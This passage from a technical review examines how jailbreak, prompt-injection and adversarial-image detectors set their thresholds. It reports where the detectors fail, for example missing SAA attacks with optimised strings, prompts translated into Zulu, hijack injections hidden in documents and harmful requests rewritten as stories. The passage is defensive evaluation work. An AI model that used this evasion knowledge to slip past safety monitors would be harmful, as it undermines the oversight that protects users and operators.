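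| BIM | 97.5 / 96.0 | 86.8 / 77.2 | 95.0 / 93.9 |
| AutoAttack | 88.9 / 85.1 | 80.5 / 72.1 | 88.8 / 51.8 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 / 91.0 | 91.5 / 80.1 | 99.8 / 51.4 |
| CW | 98.0 / 93.2 | 85.6 / 79.9 | 93.9 / 50.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.9 / 93.0 | 85.5 / 79.7 | 99.7 / 52.1 |
| Boundary attack | 96.6 / 90.9 | 80.2 / 79.3 | 92.1 / 59.9 |

The scene-statistics detector transferred well to Auto-PGD and BIM, which are variants of the fast gradient attack it was trained on, but did little better than guessing on most other attacks. The same detector reached 99.8% on DeepFool after training on it, so the pixels contain evidence of that attack. The random forest didn't learn to use that evidence from the fast gradient examples.

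Accuracy on such a test is the same as balanced accuracy, so 51.4% on DeepFool means the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by only 2.8 points. The same trained detector was 94.6% accurate on the fast gradient method, so its false-positive rate must be below 11%. It therefore caught between about 3% and 14% of DeepFool images. A lower threshold might have caught more, but accuracy at one threshold isn't enough to tell whether the detector failed because of its threshold or because its scores ranked the images poorly.

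On this evidence, the features matter at least as much as the training attack. All three detectors were trained on the same attack and used the same kind of classifier, yet on DeepFool one lost 9 points and another lost 48. A builder who had tested transfer only on BIM and Auto-PGD would have been as confident in choosing the scene-statistics detector as the transport detector.

Karkar and colleagues also retrained the networks so that images move as little as possible from block to block. This generally improved detection of the attacks used to train the detector, but it helped less with unseen attacks and sometimes hurt. They suggest that the retraining makes the training attack's features less varied, so the detector generalizes less well to other attacks. They also note that setting limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of clean images' total movement requires no attack examples and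 detects some attacks at a high rate.

### Relative scoring bias

Ye and colleagues give a general way to measure the effect of training on known anomalies. Let s be a score from normal data alone and s′ a score that also uses labelled anomalies. Each score gets the threshold that produces the same false-positive rate. The relative scoring bias is the difference in detection rates:

ξ(s, s′) = D(s′) − D(s)

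A positive value of ξ is an improvement, despite the name. Each type of anomaly has its own value of ξ, so the same training set can help against some types and hurt against others. In the example with two layers, ξ is about 5 points for attack A, −28 for B and 7 for C.

Their Proposition 1 writes ξ in terms of score distributions. Let F₀(u) be the share of clean inputs with a score of u or less, F_a(u) the same share for the anomaly, and q one minus the false-positive budget. The threshold is then F₀⁻¹(q), and F_a at that threshold is the share of anomalies the detector misses. With primes for the second score,

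ξ = F_a(F₀⁻¹(q)) − F′_a(F′₀⁻¹(q))

This is the miss rate under the first score minus the miss rate under the second. If all the scores are normally distributed, it becomes

ξ = Φ((μ₀ + σ₀z − μ_a)/σ_a) − Φ((μ₀′ + σ₀′z − μ_a′)/σ_a′)

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and z = Φ⁻¹(q), which is 1.645 for a 5% budget. The means μ and standard deviations σ have the subscript 0 for clean inputs and a for the anomaly.

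According to the formula, training on known attacks can change detection of a new attack even if the new attack's scores don't change. Suppose clean scores follow N(0,1) and the new attack's scores follow N(1.5,1). At a 5% budget, the detector catches 44% of the new attack's inputs. If training widens the clean scores to a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.47 and detection drops to 17%. If training narrows them to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.82 and detection rises to 75%.

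Ye and colleagues also bound the number of inputs n needed to estimate ξ. If π is the share of anomalies in the sample, an error of at most e with probability 1 − δ takes a number of inputs that grows as

log(1/δ) / (π²e²)

Halving either the error or the share of anomalies takes four times as many inputs. The bound is very cautious. With 10% anomalies, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, its first term alone is about 5 million inputs, whereas a detection rate measured on 1,000 anomalies has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Its assumptions are a bigger obstacle to using it. The sampled anomalies must come from the same distribution as those the detector will face, so an operator can estimate ξ for attacks already collected but not for unseen ones.

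### Shirts, sneakers and misuse of radio spectrum

Ye and colleagues measured these effects with six models on three datasets, setting every threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. One of the models, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place normal data near a fixed centre and scores each input by its distance from that centre. Another, Deep SAD, does the same but also pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre.

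In their clothing experiment, tops are normal and the other nine kinds of clothing are anomalies. They trained Deep SVDD on 6,000 tops, and Deep SAD on the same tops plus labelled shirts, sneakers or an equal mix of both. The detection rates were:

| Test class | Tops only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
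| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look like tops, and training on them greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, which resemble shirts, but detection of boots fell from 92% to 29%. The average detection rate over the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%, so reporting only the average would have hidden both effects.

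Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, was much safer. The average over the other eight classes rose from 32% to 45%, and no class lost more than a point. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to change its score a lot to separate normal data from anomalies that resemble it, and that this change affects other anomalies unevenly.

The rule has exceptions. A different model also trained on tops and sneakers detected only 11% of trousers, down from 32%. Mixing shirts and sneakers restored detection of boots and sandals, but detection of trousers fell to 5%, and it fell for every mix Ye and colleagues tried.

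The spectrum data are closer to a security problem. They contain measurements of mobile radio signals during normal use and during four kinds of misuse, two of them on a wide band of frequencies and two on a narrow band. Ye and colleagues trained Deep SAD on 20,000 normal measurements and 2,000 of one misuse type:

| Misuse | Normal only | With narrowband (10 ms) | With wideband (unblocked) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
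| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, blocked | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Narrowband misuse resembles normal traffic, and the detector missed nearly all of it when trained without labels. Adding labelled examples of one narrowband attack let it detect both that attack and the other narrowband attack. The same examples cut detection of wideband attacks from almost perfect to half or less. An operator who checked only the narrowband attacks would see a large improvement and miss this loss. Training on unblocked wideband misuse changed little, because the detector already caught it.

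Labels helped most when the new anomaly resembled the labelled one and the detector had previously missed it. They did the most harm when the labelled anomaly resembled normal data and the new one resembled neither. Adversarial images are designed to look like clean images, so they would fall into the riskier group. But Ye and colleagues measured similarity between raw inputs, and a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in a network's features, so this pattern may not apply directly to adversarial images.

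A broader set of examples can reduce the dependence on one type. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) describe "outlier exposure", which uses a large, varied collection of natural images as example anomalies during training. This method has outperformed training on normal data alone on many image benchmarks. The collection can still be unrepresentative, particularly when the normal data are not natural images. For handwritten digits, they used handwritten letters instead.

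### Tuning without real outliers

Mondal and colleagues found that the results of several leading outlier detectors vary considerably with the tuning set, enough to change which detector ranks first. A published ranking therefore partly reflects the examples used for tuning. Their alternative, tuning on hidden training classes, takes five steps:

1. Choose some classes at random and train a copy of the network on the remaining classes. The hidden classes are now unfamiliar to that copy.
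2. Repeat this with other random choices and with different numbers of hidden classes. For CIFAR-10 they hid between one and five classes, ten times each, which makes 50 networks.
3. For each number of hidden classes, search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC across the copies.
4. Draw fresh samples from the same classes to decide which number of hidden classes worked best.
5. Use the settings for that number with the original network, which has trained on every class.

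Averaging over many copies makes the settings depend less on any one choice of hidden classes. With a single set of attacks, there is no averaging to reduce the settings' dependence on that set.

For the detector with seven settings, tuning on hidden classes gave a better AUROC than tuning on random noise or FGSM images in 10 of 12 tests with CIFAR networks and 12 of 15 with ImageNet networks. Random noise was a particularly bad substitute. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on handwritten digits, noise gave an AUROC of 52%, compared with 77% for FGSM images and 79% for hidden classes. For ASH, a detector with a single setting, FGSM images often worked better than hidden classes.

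Real outliers still have some advantages. Mondal and colleagues compared their method with the benchmark's tuning sets, which contain real unfamiliar images, and called the results generally comparable. For the detector with seven settings on the full ImageNet, replacing these images with hidden classes raised the AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1% on outliers similar to the training images, but lowered it from 95.3% to 91.9% on very different outliers. A hidden class comes from the same collection as the training images, so it may be a better substitute for similar outliers than for distant ones. Not every detector showed this pattern.

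The method requires training many copies of the network. This took Mondal and colleagues about half an hour per experiment with small convolutional networks, but they acknowledge that it could require a lot of computation for large language models. The method also has no obvious equivalent for attacks, because images from a hidden class are unfamiliar but not altered to fool the classifier.

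## Detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections

In some of the image experiments, using examples of one attack changed the detection of other attacks by tens of percentage points. Tests on language models in 2026 found equally large effects. They also found that a threshold computed from tidy benchmark prompts can produce several times the intended false-positive rate on real users' prompts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described how they chose thresholds for classifiers intended for production, and both relied partly on known attacks.

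### How MTK scores a prompt

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose that in a model's early layers, a jailbreak may still resemble the harmful request it was built from, but that it avoids a refusal by drifting towards benign prompts in later layers. Their detector, MTK, looks for this drift by comparing each prompt with a fixed set of example prompts called anchors. The released version has 800 benign and 800 harmful anchors.

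1. At each layer, MTK sorts all the anchors by how close their activations are to the prompt's.
2. It finds the k nearest benign anchors and averages their positions in the sorted list.
3. The averages from successive layers form the prompt's trajectory.
4. An outlier detector, fitted only on the trajectories of benign prompts, scores how unusual this trajectory is.

If m_j is the number of harmful anchors closer than the j-th nearest benign one, the average position at a layer is

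r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

With k = 3 and no harmful anchors nearby, the benign anchors take positions 1, 2 and 3, so r is 2. If the order is harmful, benign, benign, harmful, harmful, benign, the benign anchors take positions 2, 3 and 6, and r rises to 3.67.

MTK needs no jailbreaks for training, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage. Its harmful anchors are plain requests, but MTK uses them to score every prompt. Zhang and colleagues report 95% detection on Llama-2, with false alarms on 5% of benign prompts and on 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

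### A 5% threshold on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* tests MTK's released code on four language models with twelve families of published jailbreaks. It also tests three other detectors that use a model's internals. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples, HiddenDetect measures how far the model's hidden states point towards a refusal, and a linear probe applies logistic regression to the activations of MTK's anchors. The baseline is a perplexity score, which uses only the text.

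MTK's threshold was first set by applying the quantile rule, with a 5% budget, to 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On Llama-2, the false-positive rate on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, the rate was 23.6% for Llama-2, 11.6% for Llama-3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna.

The small calibration set cannot explain this. Chance alone would keep the measured false-positive rate below about 9% in 95% of cases, and ToxicChat calibration sets of the same size gave lower rates. A likelier cause is that 300 of MTK's benign anchors also come from Dolly, so Dolly prompts have unusually similar neighbours and get low scores. The threshold would then be too low for prompts from other sources. The problem also affects other detectors. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, thresholds set on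 Dolly gave false-positive rates above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

The extra false alarms also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. These are the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
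| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With thresholds set on Dolly, MTK leads GradSafe by 19 points, but most of that lead comes from raising three times as many false alarms. With thresholds set on ToxicChat, the detectors' false-positive rates are all between 4% and 6%, and MTK trails GradSafe by almost 13 points.

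### An AUROC of 0.918 with 0.2% detection

With the false-positive rate back near 5%, MTK's detection varied enormously between families. The starkest case is SAA, an attack that wraps a harmful request in a fixed template and adds an optimised string of characters:

| Model | AUROC on SAA | Detection of SAA, 5% budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
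| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% |

If clean and SAA scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would imply about 63% detection at a 5% false-positive rate. The real SAA scores are bunched together, and on Llama-3 they lie above the scores of most benign prompts but just below the threshold. The AUROC is therefore high even though the detector misses nearly every attack.

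The bunching makes the ROC curve very steep. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. The false-positive rates come from 500 benign prompts, so the difference between them is 11 prompts. When the threshold is set from 200 clean inputs to allow 5% false positives, the true false-positive rate exceeds 7% about one time in ten, as shown earlier. The random choice of calibration inputs could therefore decide whether the detector catches hardly any SAA prompts or most of them.

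The researchers call these misses operating-point failures because the overall ranking is good. For an operator limited to a 5% false-alarm rate, they are ranking failures as this report uses the term, since enough benign prompts score above the SAA cluster to reach that limit. For an operator who could accept 8%, the same misses on Llama-2 would be threshold failures. The extra 2.2 points would add about 2,200 false alarms per 100,000 clean inputs. If 100 SAA attacks arrived with those inputs, the detector would catch 89 more of them, with about 25 extra false alarms for each one. Labelled attacks help an operator decide here whether to raise the limit, but only for attacks whose scores fall in the same narrow band.

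The SAA prompts in the original collection all make the same request, so the researchers built 850 more with different requests. Detection was again 11% on Llama-2 and about 1% on Llama-3. Without the optimised string, detection rose to 94% and 97%. On the three models where MTK misses SAA, SAA prompts have even fewer harmful anchors near them than benign prompts do. MTK measures how far a trajectory departs from the usual benign pattern rather than how harmful the prompt is.

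Even with a 1% budget, perplexity catches every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, although its average detection rate over all twelve families on these models is at most 17%. A detector that reserved a small part of its budget for perplexity would probably catch the SAA prompts with little loss of detection on the other families. The researchers recommend perplexity as a complementary signal but did not test such a combination.

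SAA is not the only gap. Among the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and detection below 20% at the 5% budget. With SAA left out, 9 still did, usually because of prompts translated into Zulu. At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK's own averages show how little the AUROC says about this range:

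| Model | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 1% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

Vicuna has the lowest AUROC but the highest detection rate at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate may be higher partly because its actual false-positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 0.6% for Llama-3 and Mistral.

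### Adding one attack family to the anchors

An obvious remedy for the SAA misses is to show MTK some examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the 800 harmful anchors with prompts shaped like SAA, none of them from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each time they refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. In each cell below, the first number is detection of SAA and the second is average detection of the other eleven families, both averaged over three sets of anchors:

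| Model | Original anchors | Control | SAA-shaped anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, a builder who tested only on SAA would see detection rise from almost nothing to 100% with no increase in the false-alarm budget. This gain is real for SAA but misleading as a forecast for new attacks, because detection fell by about 6 points on average for the eleven families that did not supply anchors. In terms of relative scoring bias, the changes are about +100 points for SAA and −6 on average for the others.

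Averaging over all twelve families would hide the loss. On Llama-3, the average rises from 72% to 75% because one family's large gain outweighs smaller losses in the other eleven. On Vicuna, it rises from 52% to 53%.

Detection of the other attack families probably falls because every prompt's score depends on the anchors. New anchors can make benign trajectories more varied, which raises the threshold, or make other attacks look more ordinary. A fixed budget does not by itself force this trade-off, since it limits alarms only on clean inputs, and catching one attack does not reduce how many others can be caught.

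Results on the other models show that the effect is hard to predict. On Llama-2, the control change reduced detection of the other families as much as the SAA-shaped anchors did, so the anchors greatly improved detection of SAA with no visible additional loss on the other families. On Mistral, the anchors reduced detection of SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. In one variant of the Mistral experiment, detection of SAA dropped to zero.

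Redrawing the anchors at random can also change detection rates, so a score from one set of anchors is a poor guide to the score from another. When the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and drew new anchors from the same sources, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the released code with 50 random seeds, which change the anchors, the test sample and the outlier detector. The seeds in MTK's published configuration ranked first by mean AUROC for three models and second for Llama-2. Median detection of SAA on Mistral across those runs was 30%, compared with 100% for the published seed. The researchers do not speculate about why the published seeds were chosen.

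Three badly formatted entries among the possible harmful anchors often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. Across 50 draws, the AUROC on SAA tended to rise with the number of these entries included (a rank correlation of 0.83).

These detection rates do not measure how much harm a detector would prevent. The researchers checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The attackers also did not try to evade the detectors.

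### Prompt-injection classifiers with a frozen threshold

*Confidently Wrong* tests three trained classifiers that anyone can download: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. The study sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on 399 benign prompts, for a 1% false-positive budget, and keeps it for every other test. A fourth detector uses a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether an input contains an injection. Its score is the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no".

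The attacks come in four groups. Direct injections are standalone prompts. Hidden injections sit inside a document and either add harmful content, such as a scam, or hijack the task with an innocent-looking instruction, such as one to answer in another language. The fourth group consists of jailbreaks. In each cell, the first number is the share of attacks missed and the second is the false-positive rate on the clean inputs of that test:

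| Detector | Direct | Hidden, harmful content | Hidden, task hijack | Jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% / 1.0% | 65.0% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 39.7% | 13.6% / 1.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53.2% / 1.0% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 1.0% / 16.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 83.7% / 1.0% | 90.0% / 2.7% | 96.7% / 2.7% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Language-model judge | 31.2% / 1.0% | 46.7% / 0.1% | 80.5% / 0.1% | 8.1% / 8.8% |

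The three classifiers miss between 1% and 97% of attacks at thresholds meant to give the same false-positive rate. That rate is 1.0% for direct injections because the threshold was set on the same benign prompts used to measure the rate. Elsewhere the false-positive rate ranges from 0.1% to 39.7%, so the detectors' miss rates cannot be compared fairly.

The study ran the hidden injections against two small language models, and about 41% to 43% succeeded. For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, attacks that the detector missed succeeded about as often as attacks that it caught.

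### A ranking failure and a probable threshold failure

On hijack injections, ProtectAI-v2 flags 31% of attacks and 40% of clean documents. Its AUROC is 0.42, so an attack usually scores lower than a clean document. This is a ranking failure. The study confirms it by resetting the thresholds with clean documents from the new test, again for a 1% budget:

| Detector | Attacks | Missed, frozen threshold | Missed, reset threshold |
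| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmful content | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Task hijack | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Harmful content | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Task hijack | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Task hijack | 96.7% | 100% |

Resetting the threshold brings false alarms back within the budget, but the detectors then miss even more attacks. Before the reset, they caught attacks mostly because they flagged far more inputs of every kind.

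The judge also misses most hijack injections (80.5%), but the problem is its threshold. Its AUROC is 0.909, but its scores on this test are compressed, so the threshold set on direct prompts is too high. It flags only 0.1% of the clean documents, a tenth of its 1% budget, so a lower threshold could catch more attacks without exceeding the budget.

It is less clear how many more attacks the judge would catch if its threshold were reset. *Confidently Wrong* treats the whole problem as one of threshold placement but gives no detection rate for the judge after a reset. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would give a detection rate of about 33% at a 1% false-positive rate and 60% at 5%. At the 1% rate, the judge would still miss most of the attacks it misses now. The AUROC doesn't guarantee even these detection rates. A curve that stayed at 19.5% detection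 until the false-positive rate reached 11% and then jumped to 100% would have the same area, and the SAA results on Llama-2 show that real curves can jump like this.

All these thresholds come from clean inputs alone, but the scores still depend on what the classifiers learned from their training attacks. To find out what they had learned to recognise, the study compared their scores on harmful and innocent-looking instructions, both on their own and inside documents. Only the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI-v2 scored any group above 0.1 on average. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave harmful instructions on their own an average of 0.105 and innocent-looking ones 0.001, so it appears to respond to harmful wording. ProtectAI-v2 gave innocent-looking instructions an average of 0.523 on their own but only 0.070 inside a document, where they are hidden injections.

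If a classifier has never learned to recognise some attacks, setting its threshold from clean data alone will not fix the problem and can hide it. The operator sees the intended 1% false-positive rate on familiar prompts, but the clean scores contain no information about which attacks the classifier misses.

The evidence on hidden injections is limited to 60 attacks with harmful content and 150 hijacks, all from one benchmark and all with the instruction at the end of the document. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 clearly misses most hijacks of this kind, with a 95% interval of 62% to 77% for its miss rate, but rates could differ on other documents.

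### Repeated attempts at one task

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one input. An AI agent may make several attempts at a task, and the detector can raise a false alarm on any of them. If each of ten attempts has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, therefore sets thresholds from the highest score within each task. In one test, an agent read tool results that contained injected instructions, and monitors used the activations of a Qwen model to predict whether the agent would obey them. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which an injection succeeded. It also raised no false alarms on the 75 tasks that had harmless attempts, so the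 threshold may have been too high. For the two main monitors that used activations, thresholds meant to allow false alarms on at most 10% of tasks produced them on 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been under 0.2%.

Like Tong and colleagues, Gao requires 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate stays within the budget. For a 5% budget, this takes at least 59 independent clean tasks, whereas the quantile rule can set a threshold with 19. A second test had only 23 such tasks, so Gao set no threshold and reported that the monitor could not be used at that budget.

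A detector with a higher AUROC can have a lower detection rate at the chosen false-positive budget. In an exploratory test of monitors that predict refusals, Gao trained one to rank inputs well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-positive rate fell. A similar attempt for a 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

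### Thresholds in production classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic set thresholds for two classifiers that guard a language model. One checks the user's input and the other the model's output as it appears. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype, designed mainly to catch attacks, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use.

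For the improved version, they tried combinations of the two thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks in a jailbreak dataset, subject to three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat
- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points more false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

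Because there are two scores, the split of permitted false alarms between the classifiers depends on the known jailbreaks. If those jailbreaks are detectable mainly in the output, for example, the search will set a high threshold for the input classifier.

With the classifiers, the system blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The attempts used techniques left out of the training augmentation, but the description of the threshold search does not rule out that the same attempts were used to set the thresholds. Two thresholds are unlikely to overfit to thousands of individual attempts, but they can favour the jailbreak methods in the collection. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

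*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule for several classifiers. It set thresholds without attacks, so that 0.1% of WildChat conversations would trigger a refusal. The resulting systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production queries. These thresholds transferred much better than MTK's Dolly thresholds, probably in part because WildChat, like production traffic, consists of real conversations.

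One of these systems has two stages. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which can refuse them. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold from clean data alone, using the 0.1% budget, but chose the first stage's threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from internal testing would reach the second. About 10% of traffic did. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers another automatic check, so a loose threshold makes sense there, and known attacks help show how loose it has to be. The risk is that new attacks will score low in the first stage and never reach the more accurate classifier.

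The final system replaces the first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system refused 0.05% of queries. Known attacks influenced the design of its second stage, which averages the probe's score with another classifier's. In related experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best results on the test attacks. Equal weights did nearly as well, so tuning on the test attacks probably inflated the results very little.

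Google DeepMind's method gives attacks more influence over the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. The best threshold is therefore the score that is ten times as likely among attacks as among ordinary prompts. An operator would choose the same threshold if one input in 1,000 were an attack and a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms.

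The validation data contained only one kind of attack, short prompts. The probe they selected for further study had these results:

| Attacks | Used in training | Used to set threshold | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompts | yes | yes | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | yes | no | 26.3% |
| Requests inside very long inputs | no | no | 3.0% |
| Existing jailbreaks | no | no | 2.4% |
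| Requests rewritten as stories by a model | no | no | 42.5% |

The threshold worked better on two of the new kinds of attack than on the kind used to set it, but much worse on the rewritten requests. Results on short prompts alone would not have predicted either outcome.

Changing how the probe calculates its score can reduce the number of misses. A version that combines the scores for individual tokens differently missed 23.0% of the rewritten requests. It flagged slightly fewer ordinary short prompts (0.5% instead of 0.7%) but more ordinary long ones (1.9% instead of 1.2%). Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but they do not say that those probes use this rule to set their thresholds.

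## Test designs that overstate a tuned detector

Researchers can overstate how well a tuned detector works by testing it on the outliers they tuned it on, randomly splitting the same sources into tuning and test sets, choosing a new threshold for each test set, or comparing detectors at different false-positive rates. Testing against only one kind of attack can also miss a weakness against another, as it would have with Google DeepMind's probe.

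### Two datasets or three

If a builder tunes a detector on one collection of outliers and tests it on more of the same, the result describes only that collection. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, added a third dataset. Their procedure, OD-test, works as follows:

1. Build the detector from clean training images, leaving open whatever requires outliers, such as the threshold.
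2. Choose one outlier dataset and fit the open parts so that they separate it from other clean images.
3. Test the result on fresh clean images and an equal weight of outliers from a third dataset.
4. Repeat for every compatible choice of the three datasets and average the accuracy.

The comparison covered 308 triplets of datasets for this test and 46 pairs for the usual one. The difference was most striking for a plain binary classifier, a whole network trained to tell clean images from the tuning outliers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the pairs but 68% on the triplets, where guessing would give 50%.

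Clean images make up half of each test and come from the same source in both, so the false-positive rate should barely change. The fall of about 32 points in accuracy therefore means that detection fell by about 64 points, to roughly 36%.

Accuracy was generally overstated more for detectors with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers. But limited freedom did not guarantee high accuracy. ODIN, which has only a few settings, did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

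Shafaei and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar images but not adversarial ones, so their figures don't apply to attacks. They also report averages with confidence intervals, which describe how precisely they measured the average. Results vary much more between individual triplets, and a builder with a single tuning collection faces that wider variation.

### Random splits of the same sources

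This problem is harder to see in prompt datasets, because a benchmark can combine many sources and still test on familiar ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or tool results, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary prompts. The paper's detector is a logistic regression on a language model's activations.

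In the usual test, five-fold cross-validation, every dataset contributes prompts to both the training and the test data. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on all datasets except one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. (Fomin merged a set of 114 password-extraction prompts into a much larger one with the same task, leaving 17 datasets.) The AUROCs were:

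| Language model | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports losses of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For Llama, the chance that a benign prompt scores above an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

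A probable reason is that the classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so identifying any of these eleven is enough to determine the label. For example, every prompt in the password dataset has the same system message about a secret password. A classifier that recognised this message could label the whole dataset correctly without learning anything about extraction attempts. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

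Holding out individual attack strings does not stop a test from overstating a detector's performance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* examines PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose published training data include 1,116 inputs from the benchmark BIPIA. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA injections, even though none of the attack strings in the test appeared in its training data. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings and were embedded in the same kinds of email, table and code. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool outputs for AI agents, PIGuard caught 2.1%.

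### Why standard remedies did not close the gap

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means a feature's weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama, 14 (28%) had a retention of 0.5 or less, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. The share counted as shortcuts depends heavily on the cut-off, and would range from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

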